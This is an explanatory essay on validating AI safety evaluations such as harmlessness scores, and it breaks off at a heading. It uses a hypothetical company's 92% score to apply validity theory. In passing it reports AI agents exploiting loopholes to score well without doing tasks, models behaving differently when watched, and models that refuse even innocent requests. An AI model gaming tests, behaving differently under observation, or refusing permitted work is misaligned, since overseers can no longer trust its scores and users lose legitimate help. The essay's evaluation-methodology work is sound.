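# How to validate AI evaluations whose criteria, such as harmlessness or honesty, are assigned by the evaluator

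## What it means to assign a criterion to an AI system

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system a set of tasks and turns the results into a score. Most systems evaluated today are language models, which produce text in reply to text. Developers, customers and regulators use the scores to compare models and decide which to release, buy or restrict. Some evaluations score a plain fact about the output, such as whether a sum is correct. Others score harmlessness, honesty or fairness, which someone must define before scoring can begin. The evaluator usually defines them, and is often also the developer. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes much of the testing as still taking place inside the companies that build the models. Validating a score means finding out whether it supports the conclusions people draw from it.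 This is harder for harmlessness than for sums because the people who measure harmlessness have usually also defined it.

### Observed properties and assigned criteria

An assigned criterion is a property whose meaning the evaluator sets by a definition or rule. Harmfulness is an example, because no one can tell whether a reply is harmful by inspecting it until someone has decided which effects count as harm, and to whom. An observed property, by contrast, can be determined from the system or its output without a value judgement, such as whether a sum is right or whether a program deleted a file.

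One way to tell the two apart is to imagine two people who agree on every fact about a reply: what it contains, who asked for it, what the asker could do with it. If they could still give it different grades, the grade depends on something assigned. (Observed properties rest on conventions too, such as what counts as one word, but hardly anyone contests them.)

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, draw much the same distinction between "descriptive" and "normative" tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 is descriptively better than GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, but one may judge it normatively worse because it can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety tests, makes the related point that correctness is easier to define for a test of ability than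 for a test of safety.

The best-known assigned criteria in the field come from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, written at the AI company Anthropic. They proposed to call an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and gave short notes on each word:

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as long as this is not harmful. It asks for details that it needs, and ideally redirects a request that rests on a misunderstanding.
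- An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It does not mislead users about its uncertainty, its abilities or, so far as it has access to them, its internal states.
- A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice.

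Askell and her co-authors chose the three words partly because they are simple and memorable, and called them "subtle and ambiguous" and "at least somewhat subjective". They wrote that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures, and depends on who is asking, when and where. They made whoever deploys the system responsible for the definition. In an appendix, they described their underlying account of alignment as "still vague". It does not settle, for instance, whose preferences count or how to combine them when they conflict.

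The same appendix shows that another team could easily have chosen a different list without getting any fact wrong. Helpfulness and harmlessness can be defined as a single property, but Askell and colleagues kept them separate because active harm and a withheld benefit are easier to tell apart in practice. They also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to human feedback and carries out instructions as intended.

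### Most criteria are mixed

Few criteria are entirely assigned. If someone who wants to make a nerve agent asks a model for help, a chemist can observe whether the reply contains synthesis steps, but the judgement that this counts as harm is assigned. A rule that forbids "usable" synthesis steps is partly observed and partly assigned, because the chemist can say what a reader would still need to work out, but someone else has to decide how much missing detail makes the steps unusable. Honesty depends more on observed properties, and Askell's team called it the most objective of their three criteria. An evaluator can check factual claims against the record, but must still judge whether a true but selective answer "misleads".

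Two evaluators can agree on what a reply contains and still disagree about whether it is harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the reply did not facilitate the requested harm. In one scenario, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection and then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Under grading that the company calls "deliberately conservative", Anthropic's evaluation flagged many replies of this type for their procedural detail, including ones that actively discouraged drug use. A clinic that provides clean needles to reduce harm would probably have judged the same replies harmless.

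A detailed written rule is easier to apply, but someone still chose it. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test built from innocent-looking requests with risky consequences, grades replies against written rubrics. It acknowledges that the result reflects the norm of its human reviewers, mostly researchers and engineers at a US workplace, rather than an objective definition of safety.

### A company that reports 92%

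Suppose a company defines "harmless" as giving no usable help with any crime on a list. It writes 400 prompts that ask for such help, collects its model's replies, and has a second language model grade each reply pass or fail against the definition. 368 replies pass, so the company reports a harmlessness score of 92%.

The 400 prompts and the grading rule form a benchmark, a fixed test that different people can run on different models to compare the results. A person who grades replies is a rater, and a language model that does so is a model judge. Companies use model judges because human grading is slow and expensive.

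The company's test is also a propensity evaluation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model that could explain how to pick a lock but declines to has the capability without the propensity. Propensities can differ widely between models. The safety start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the assigned task, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for one model to 62.8% for another.

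Capability can still affect a propensity score. GPT-2 would probably pass much of the 400-prompt test because it lacks the knowledge to give harmful answers, and a model that declined every request would score 100%. Anthropic guards against indiscriminate refusal by also reporting an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. The company in the example has no such figure.

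Changing the assigned part of the rule can change the score even when the model and its replies stay the same. Suppose that in 12 of the 32 failures, as in the injection reply, the model declines the request and then adds safety information. If the company decides that safety information is not "usable help", those 12 become passes and the score rises to 95%.

### What readers may conclude from the number

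People will repeat the company's 92% in support of very different claims. Roughly from the most modest to the most ambitious, they are:

1. The judge passed 92% of these replies.
2. Of these replies, 92% meet the company's definition.
3. The model would meet the definition on about 92% of prompts like these.
4. The model seldom gives usable help with these crimes when people really ask for it.
5. The model is harmless, or at least safer than the one before it.
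6. The model is safe to release.

The judge passed 368 replies, but they meet the definition only if the judge applied it correctly.

Generalizing from the tested prompts to similar ones requires statistical inference. AI 800-3, a report from NIST, the United States standards institute, is about estimating "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy beyond the particular questions in a benchmark, and its uncertainty. If the 400 prompts in the running example were a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error would be √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or about 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 89% to 95%. Prompts written by a company's staff are rarely a random draw, so the uncertainty is usually larger than this interval suggests.

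Real use differs from the test in other ways, some of them large. Anthropic ran its harmful prompts on Claude Fable 5.1 in two configurations. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message), the harmless response rate was 94.67%. On the consumer site claude.ai, with a near-final version of its system prompt, it was 99.53%. The underlying model is the same, but its failure rate was about eleven times as high in the first configuration, so neither figure measures the harmlessness of the model itself.

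Readers often conclude from test results that "the model is harmless". Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, criticize current language for conflating resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. The benchmark suite HELM Safety averages five tests into one figure, which people commonly read as a measurement of model safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). In a post quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic explained that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

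A score alone cannot support a claim about whether to release a model. That claim also depends on how many failures are tolerable, what else could go wrong, and what the public would lose if the company held the model back. A failure rate of about one in twelve might be acceptable for shoplifting tips but would be unacceptable for nerve agents. A pass rate alone doesn't show this difference in severity. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they examined rely mainly or wholly on proportions of binary outcomes, and that only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

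### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score for a proposed use. A score can be reliable without being valid. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition of validity from the professional standards for psychological testing, though not every theorist accepts it.

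Suppose the company runs its judge a second time on the same 400 replies. The two runs agree on 396 of them, the four changes cancel out, and the total is again 92%, so the judge is very reliable. Two specialists in the listed crimes then read all the replies using the company's definition. They confirm the 32 failures, but they find that 40 of the 368 passes open with a polite refusal and then give usable help. The judge had been responding to the opening sentence. By the company's definition, the score should have been 328 out of 400, or 82%.

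Repeating the test would not have revealed the error. A third run would give 92% again, and using four times as many prompts would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong figure, from about 2.7 points to 1.3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the general problem as one of coverage, since a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically missing part of what it was supposed to measure.

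Poor reliability makes it hard to compare models from a single run, even if the judge's scores are right on average. If the judge's totals varied between 86% and 98% from run to run, the company could not tell from one run whether a new model that scored 94% was better than the old one.

The specialists' 82% is correct under the company's definition of "usable". A rival with a stricter definition might read the same replies and arrive at 75%. That difference would come from using a different rule, whereas the judge's ten-point error came from failing to follow the company's rule.

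### Kinds of validity

Evaluators have no standard way to check all this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released for comment in early 2026, describes consistent practices for the validity of AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Psychologists and educational testers have worked on the problem for much longer, and Salaudeen and colleagues adapt those fields' classification of validity to AI. The classification has five main kinds of validity, two of which they divide further.

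Psychologists call an attribute that a score is supposed to capture, such as harmlessness, a "construct". Salaudeen and colleagues reserve "criterion" for something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a given textbook, which is nearly the opposite of an assigned criterion. In "criterion validity", the word means an outside standard used to check the score.

| Kind of validity | General question | Question about the company's 92% |
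|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the evaluation cover all relevant cases? | Do the 400 prompts cover every listed crime, and the ways in which people ask for help with it? |
| Criterion: predictive | Does the score predict later outcomes? | After release, do models with high scores give less usable help with these crimes than models with low ones? |
| Criterion: concurrent | Does the score agree with another validated assessment under the same conditions? | Would an expert panel with a proven record reach a similar verdict on the same model? |
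| Construct: structural | Does the score reflect the structure of the construct? | Do results on fraud, drugs and weapons rise and fall together, as one total implies? |
| Construct: convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of the same construct? | Do other harmlessness tests rank models in the same order? |
| Construct: discriminant | Does the score separate constructs that should be distinct? | Could a habit of refusing everything, or ignorance of crime, produce the same 92%? |
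| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does the score survive long conversations, other languages and a different system prompt? |
| Consequential | What are the real effects of interpreting and using the score? | What happens to the model and its users once the company trains towards the score? |

How much each question matters depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs, so a score that cannot support "the model is safe to release" may still support a narrower claim. They add that when a claim concerns exactly the thing measured, construct validity is trivially satisfied, and evaluators mostly still need to check coverage and whether the result transfers to other settings.

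The company could declare that "harmless" means only passing its own rule, so that the 92% directly measures what the company means by the word. That would be consistent, but a customer who bought the model because it was "harmless" in the ordinary sense would then have no reason to care about the 92%.

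## What a score for an assigned criterion can be right or wrong about

The specialists who corrected the company's score from 92% to 82% disagreed with it about whether the replies followed the rule. A charity for victims of stalking might accept all the specialists' verdicts and still object to the rule, because its list of crimes omits stalking. Reading the replies more carefully can settle the specialists' disagreement with the company, but not the charity's objection. Evidence about how often stalkers ask models for help would be relevant to that objection, but someone would still have to decide whether stalking belongs on the list.

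Even the question of fit may have no exact answer. Suppose the vagueness of "usable" left the specialists undecided about 12 of the 328 replies they let stand. The score would then be between 79% and 82%, and narrowing that range would require amending the rule rather than reading the replies further.

### Can a stipulated criterion be mismeasured?

If the company declares that "harmless" means passing its test, it seems to become immune to error:

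1. The company may use "harmless" to mean whatever it chooses.
2. It chooses to mean "passes our test".
3. So a model's result on the test is its harmlessness, and the result cannot be mistaken.

The conclusion follows and premise 1 is fine, but premise 2 is rarely true of real evaluations. The company defined harmlessness in words, and its judge misapplied them. For premise 2 to be true, the company would have to define harmlessness as whatever this version of the judge passes on these 400 prompts. Updating the judge would then change what "harmless" means, and a reply to any other prompt would be neither harmless nor harmful.

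*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an example that shows when a score becomes open to error. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who uses the test only to predict sweating needs nothing beyond the correlation. If they also claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they must rule out other explanations. For instance, the test might measure academic ambition, in which case threatening the students' money should produce a different result. The company's 92% becomes open to error in the same way when a customer relies on it to expect little usable help after release.

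A city council can define "high-rise" as a building over 50 metres tall, but that definition doesn't guarantee that its surveyor read the height correctly or that fire crews will struggle above that height.

### Expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl asked how psychologists could validate a test without a fully adequate standard to check it against. They answered that we say what an attribute is by setting out the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect the attribute to things people can observe, and others connect it to other attributes. Together they form a "nomological network". The tester adds the claim that the test measures the attribute, derives a prediction from the network and this claim, and collects data to check it.

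A network for harmlessness might include the predictions that a high-scoring model will still decline a request after the user rephrases it, and that it will give less help with crimes in real use than a low-scoring one. If such a prediction fails, the test may not measure the attribute, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. With natural properties, researchers can sometimes work out which. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. They now trust it more than touch because it also showed other regularities, such as melting points, more clearly.

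The meaning of an assigned criterion isn't fixed in this way. If the company's score fails to predict behaviour in long conversations, the company can say that "harmlessness" only ever applied to single replies. Cronbach and Meehl allow testers to change the network, but count this as redefining the attribute and require fresh data before anyone publishes the new version. So the company may limit its claim to single replies, but it must test that narrower claim on new prompts and give up the broader one.

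They also make validation depend on agreement about the definition. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. A needle clinic and a company that penalizes injection advice disagree in the same way about what "harmless" means, so the clinic cannot rely on the company's validation and would have to do its own.

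How much of the variation in a score counts as irrelevant also depends on how the criterion is defined. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, that correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. Now suppose that, across many models, the company's harmlessness score correlates at 0.40 with the rate at which models refuse innocent requests. By the company's wording, a model that refuses everything is perfectly harmless, so the corresponding 16% is contamination only under a different definition of harmlessness that excludes blanket refusal.

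### An attribute that causes the score

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) objected that theorists had focused too much on meaning and correlation and had neglected existence and causation. They call a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A thermometer meets this definition because heat exists and expands the mercury. They define validity more briefly in *Validity and Truth*, where a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

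It is much less clear what would qualify in the company's case. Its definition sorts replies without identifying anything inside the model that produces them. One reply may pass because training taught the model to decline, another because the model knows nothing about forging cheques, and a third because it misread the prompt. If no single attribute produces these passes, then on this account the 92% is not a valid measurement of harmlessness, even if it predicts other things well. It could still be a valid measurement of something narrower, such as a trained tendency to decline requests that resemble crime, if that tendency exists and produces the passes.

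In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about giving language models psychological tests designed for people. Such a test may produce a score for a trait the model doesn't have, just as a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They grant that nobody can prove that models lack a personality, but they object that the usual evidence could hardly have come out differently. In one reference sample, people's average scores on a five-trait personality test ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. Because some questions are scored in reverse, a model that gives the same answer to every question also scores near the middle and looks human. A harmlessness test with crude prompts has the same defect, since a model that merely reacts to the word "bomb" would do well on it.

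### Composites

A total score can be useful even when no single attribute produces it. The Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborns, adds up ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These signs often worsen together, but using the score doesn't require assuming that one hidden attribute causes all five.

Bollen and Lennox (1991), in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement*, explain why it matters whether an attribute causes the items or is made up of them. If an attribute η causes the items, each item follows an equation such as xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, where λᵢ is the strength of the effect and εᵢ is error. The items should then correlate, and the tester can drop one without changing what the test measures. If the items instead make up the attribute, the equation is η = γ₁x₁ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ, where the γs are weights and ζ is whatever the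 items leave out. Such items need not correlate, and dropping one changes the attribute itself. Removing breathing from the Apgar score, for example, would make it a different and worse score.

Harmlessness across a list of crimes looks more like a composite, a total whose parts need not rise and fall together, although whether they do is a statistical question. Validating a composite means checking that it has the right parts, that each part is rated accurately, and that the weights are defensible. Evaluators often set the weights without noticing. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry.

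Suppose that 150 of the company's 400 prompts are about fraud, 150 about drugs, 60 about burglary and 40 about weapons, and that all 32 failures its judge recorded were on weapons prompts. The score is 92% if every prompt counts equally. If the four crimes count equally, it is the mean of 100%, 100%, 100% and 20%, which is 80%. Both calculations are correct, and the company cannot determine from the replies which weights to use.

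### Dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are stable features of a system that concern what it would do under given conditions. These dispositions could play the causal role that Borsboom and colleagues require. A wine glass on a shelf, for example, is fragile because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. Capabilities vary with the demands of a task, and propensities with incentives, such as how well a user justifies a request or whether anyone seems to be watching. The quantity of interest is p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the context and hidden properties θ of the system.

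On this account, a pass rate alone is not a measurement. The paper compares it to dipping eight indicators into a cup of tea, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some marked tubes of unknown liquid. Five of the eight react, so the experimenter reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea sets off more indicators, but the percentage also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

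Measuring a disposition takes three steps, shown here for the company's model:

1. Form a hypothesis about which features of the context affect the behaviour. The company might suspect that its model gives more criminal help to users who offer a better excuse.
2. Define and measure those features independently of the model's behaviour. Raters who have seen none of the replies could grade excuses from 0 (none) to 4 (a detailed professional reason). If the company called an excuse "strong" because the model gave in to it, the reasoning would be circular.
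3. Vary the features systematically and record how the probability of the behaviour changes. The company would send every request with excuses at all five levels, several times each.

Before starting, the evaluator must also say which system it is measuring, such as the model alone or the model behind a system prompt and filters. The two can have different properties, just as a glass in a protective box is still fragile although the glass and box together may not be.

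The result is a curve showing how often a model gives usable help as the excuses improve. Suppose one model gives it in 0%, 2%, 6%, 12% and 20% of cases as the excuses improve, while another gives it in 8% of cases at every level. If each level has the same number of prompts, both models score 92%. A company that expects its users to include skilled liars should worry more about the first model.

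Voudouris and colleagues admit that no mature theory says which features of a context matter for AI systems. For requests too dangerous to test, they propose extrapolating from harmless tasks with a similar structure, and they describe finding the shared features as the main scientific challenge. A further gap matters more for assigned criteria. Their example is a propensity for honesty under pressure, but they propose to score whether the system gives disallowed procedural advice, which most people would call a matter of harmlessness. The three steps would work just as well with either label, because they measure how often the behaviour occurs, and someone still has to decide whether the label fits it.

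### Uses and consequences

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support both the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them. He treats every kind of validity evidence as part of construct validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues do not do in their version for AI. He names two ways in which a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow, as the company's would be if all 400 prompts were blunt requests in English. It can also measure something irrelevant, such as polite openings that the judge favours. Messick concedes that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. For example, skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but belongs in a test of "mathematical power" as a US teachers' council defines it.

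Messick does not think that bad effects alone make the use of a score invalid. The company might require 95% for release, get 92% and withhold the model, so that needle clinics lose a useful source of advice. If the 12 replies with safety information failed only because the judge misread the rule, the clinics' loss comes from an invalid score. If the rule does forbid such replies, Messick would treat the loss as a problem of social policy.

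Messick also counts the values implied by a label as part of what a score means. "Harmless" invites approval in a way that "declines listed crimes" does not. Some specialists complained that this puts too much into the idea of validity, and he replied that the values were already there. For assigned criteria, that reply seems right about the label, but it is less clear that a single verdict should cover both accuracy and use. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), Messick himself had called the adequacy of a measure a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use an ethical one.

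Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, judges the interpretation of a score separately from its use. The evaluator writes out the steps that lead from the responses to the claim, with the assumptions behind each, and validation means checking whether the argument is complete, coherent and plausible. To justify releasing the model, the company would have to assume at least that the judge applied the rule correctly, that the prompts represent the listed crimes, that real users ask in similar ways, and that the remaining failures are tolerable. The specialists have already refuted the first assumption. Correcting the score to 82% would not justify releasing the model, because Kane holds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use built on it. Rejecting the use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation either.

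For Kane, an interpretation must be well defined to be valid, so a company that publishes a harmlessness score without defining harmlessness has not given it a valid interpretation, whatever the data. His approach suits assigned criteria because it makes the definition an explicit premise, which the stalking charity can reject while accepting the rest of the argument. But an evaluator may leave out an assumption, as Messick noticed Kane had done in an earlier example, a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but not the one behind using a total score, that strength in some algebra skills can make up for weakness in others. A harmlessness total likewise lets good behaviour on fraud make up for bad behaviour on weapons.

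### Checks that need no true answer

Economists have long had to judge answers that they cannot compare with the truth. Clean rivers have no market price, for example, so economists value them by asking people whether they would vote for a clean-up that would raise their taxes by a given amount. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose borrowing the checks developed for these "stated-preference" surveys for AI evaluations. The main check is whether answers change in the right direction when something relevant changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant things change. Support should fall as the tax rises, and a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains.

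Alexander and Kling gave a published water-quality survey to six models, each acting as adviser to a household, and collected 16,200 votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the household earned $75,000. At that price, the share of yes votes fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These two newer models passed every check of this kind that could be scored, but on average they valued the improvements at about four and six times what people did, respectively. Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of yes and no in the prompt, so a bias towards yes might explain some of the flat results.

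Like those advisers, the company's model judge has no answer key when it classifies help as "usable" or not. Suppose the company takes 100 replies and copies each one with a polite refusal added at the front. By the company's definition the refusal is irrelevant, since a reader can use the help either way. The judge fails 60 of the originals but only 25 of the copies, and it failed the originals of all 25. It has therefore given opposite verdicts on the same help in 35 pairs, so at least 35 of its 200 verdicts are wrong. The company can work this out without knowing which replies are harmful.

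It could also delete a working step from each reply, which should never turn a pass into a fail. But a judge that passed both checks might still draw the line for "usable" in the wrong place, and Alexander and Kling warn that "consistency is not accuracy". The predictions also depend on the definition. An evaluator who thought discouraging the user makes a reply less harmful would expect the added refusal to affect the score, and might not count the 35 reversals as errors.

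### The objection that there is no ground truth

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against, and moral philosophers have not agreed on a set. Raters' labels record what those raters think. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to speak of "values" because the word prompts people to ask whose values they are.

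This is a strong objection to the claim that a model is harmless without qualification. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that 82% of the replies meet the company's definition, which the specialists could check by reading them. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova defends a large class of statements between these two, which she calls "mixed claims". These are empirical hypotheses in which at least one variable is defined in a way that presupposes a value judgement. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is one, and "the new training method made the model less harmful" is another. She thinks researchers can study such claims objectively if they make the value judgements explicit, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people concerned.

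An evaluator can score the same replies under rival definitions. For example, a new model might score higher than the old one under the company's rule (88% against 82%) and a competitor's stricter rule (81% against 75%), but lower under a clinic's rule that counts withholding safety advice as harm (79% against 83%). Anyone can verify all three comparisons. The company may then call the new model an improvement only if it specifies that this is by its own rule and its competitor's. If the new model had scored higher under all three rules, the disagreement about the definition would not have mattered for this comparison.

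The positions differ most in practice over which checks they accept as evidence.

| Position | Checks it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The test result is the criterion | Repeating the test; checking the records and arithmetic | Any finding that the judge or the prompts got harmlessness wrong |
| Network of expected relations | Coverage, comparisons with other tests, experiments, later behaviour | Validation for users who reject the definition |
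| Attribute that causes the score | Changing the attribute and observing whether the score follows | Correlations or good effects as sufficient proof of validity |
| Composite | Coverage and accuracy of each part; justification of the weights; prediction | Dropping a part because it does not correlate with the rest |
| Disposition | Controlled variation of the context, for a specified system | A pass rate or a few successful attacks as a measurement |
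| Judgement that includes consequences | All kinds of evidence, including the effects of use | Calling a test valid in itself, apart from how people read and use its scores |
| Argument for a stated use | Whatever checks the stated claim depends on | Undefined interpretations; treating a valid interpretation as permission for a use |
| Stated-preference validity | Changing relevant and irrelevant details; repeating questions; comparing formats | Accuracy against an answer key; treating coherence as correctness |
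| No ground truth for ethics | Fit with a declared set of values | Scoring a model as ethical without saying by whose values |

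## Writing the definition and choosing the test items

The company in the running example defines harmlessness in one sentence. Writing a definition, turning it into grader instructions and choosing the prompts are separate tasks, and each can fail while the others succeed.

### From a word to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from political science that divides this work into four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word. For "harmless", a shopkeeper may mean that the model doesn't help thieves, a clinic that it doesn't withhold safety advice, and a charity that it doesn't help a stalker find a former partner. Some of these meanings conflict, so no test can score them all. An evaluator who consults too few people can also miss some meanings.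 For example, a company that asks no one outside may never consider stalking.

The second level is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the word to things people can observe. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women and people over 40, and a definition that mentions threats to people's dignity. Readers could still apply this definition in many ways, so the researchers take specific patterns from research in psychology and linguistics, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in an output, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text.

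The company stopped halfway through this step, because "usable" is about as open to interpretation as "dignity". It could finish by naming three indicators: a working step, an exact quantity, and a source for a tool or material. It would also have to decide how to combine them, for instance by failing a reply that contains any one of them. A systematized concept can leave something out, as when a colleague points out to Wallach and her co-authors that their patterns miss common slurs. It can also combine its indicators badly. If the company added them up, a reply naming six hardware shops would count as worse than one giving the decisive step in making a bomb.

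The third level is the measurement instrument, which includes the people or programs that grade, their instructions, and the procedure for adding up the grades. Wallach's team considers hiring sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, and would write different guidelines for each. An instrument fails when it departs from the systematized concept, as the company's judge did when it based the grade on a polite opening.

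Applying the instrument produces the fourth level, the measurements, which here are 368 passes and a score of 92%. Social scientists often start with a fixed collection of data, but an AI evaluator usually has to create one, which means deciding which population of requests the score should describe and how to sample from it. The company's staff skipped this decision and wrote whatever 400 prompts came to mind, so the company cannot say which requests the 92% describes.

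The scheme separates arguments about the definition from arguments about the grading, so more people can take part in defining the criterion. The charity can object to a written list of crimes without knowing anything about language models. If the list were only implicit in a judge's instructions and 400 prompts, the charity would struggle to discover that stalking was missing. Evaluators may also have to move back and forth between the levels. For example, if graders cannot tell whether a step would work, the company must revise that indicator.

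### Rules for graders and surveys of graders

A definition can also leave a word's meaning to the grader. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish a prescriptive approach, in which graders must follow a definition as written, from a descriptive approach, in which they give their own view. A social media company needs the prescriptive approach to enforce a content policy, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ needs the descriptive one.

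To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, about as long as the company's definition of harmlessness. Average agreement was 73.9% in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. The short definition made no measurable difference to agreement, and people who had it seem to have relied on their own opinions.

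The choice of approach determines how to interpret disagreement between graders. Say ten people read the reply about safer injection, and six pass it while four fail it. Under a prescriptive definition, either some of them misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the company should retrain its graders or rewrite the rule. Under a descriptive definition, the six-to-four split is itself the result, and a majority vote would discard four people's opinions. However, an evaluator using descriptive labels cannot easily tell a sincere minority view from a careless click, and needs many graders to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

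Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, extend the distinction to the data that developers use to align language models. They add a second choice, between broad dimensions such as "the better answer" and specific ones such as honesty. All four combinations occur in practice:

- Broad and prescriptive: Stiennon and colleagues asked raters which summary of a text was best, but told them in detail what makes a summary good, including its coherence, purpose and style.
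- Specific and prescriptive: Thoppilan and colleagues at Google had raters label a dialogue system's replies for named traits including safety, under guidelines that derived safety from Google's own AI principles.
- Broad and descriptive: Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects votes on which of two models gave the better answer, and leaves voters to decide what "better" means.
- Specific and descriptive: the first group in the hate speech experiment labelled posts for one named trait, using their own sense of the word.

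Researchers sometimes mix the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. Kirk and colleagues found a paper that described the evaluation of summaries as subjective and, on the same page, called differences between raters "noise". An evaluator who reports a single harmlessness score is taking the prescriptive approach, because they are assuming that each reply has one correct verdict. A descriptive evaluation would have to report something else, such as the share of the public that finds each reply acceptable.

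### Whether the items match the definition

Content validity is the degree to which the test items cover what the definition covers, and nothing else. To check it, an evaluator needs the written definition, all the items, and readers who know the subject but did not write the test. The company might draw a grid with its four types of crime as rows and five ways of asking as columns: bluntly, with an excuse, inside a story, in another language, and spread over several messages. The readers then put each of the 400 prompts into one of the 20 cells, or set it aside if it belongs in none.

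Suppose the prompts fall into 9 cells and leave 11 empty, including all four for requests spread over several messages. The score doesn't cover those 11 kinds of request, so the company must write more prompts or narrow its claim. Suppose the readers also set aside 40 prompts, such as a question about how police caught a famous bank robber, because no ordinary answer could help a criminal. The model's replies to these all pass, whether or not it would help a criminal when asked. Removing them lowers the specialists' corrected score from 328 out of 400 (82%) to 288 out of 360 (80%).

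An item can also test something besides the intended criterion. If a prompt asks for help with a burglary in an obscure cipher, a weak model may pass because it cannot read the cipher. The company could check this by sending the same model harmless requests in the same cipher. If the model cannot answer those either, its passes on the burglary prompts are not evidence of restraint.

The grid measures coverage only relative to a definition. The company never made stalking a row, so the grid doesn't show its absence as an empty cell. A test can therefore have perfect content validity under a definition that the charity rejects. The columns are also a choice. The company's one-sentence rule doesn't mention ways of asking, and an evaluator who left out the last column would have found far fewer gaps in the same 400 prompts.

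### How often benchmark designers do this

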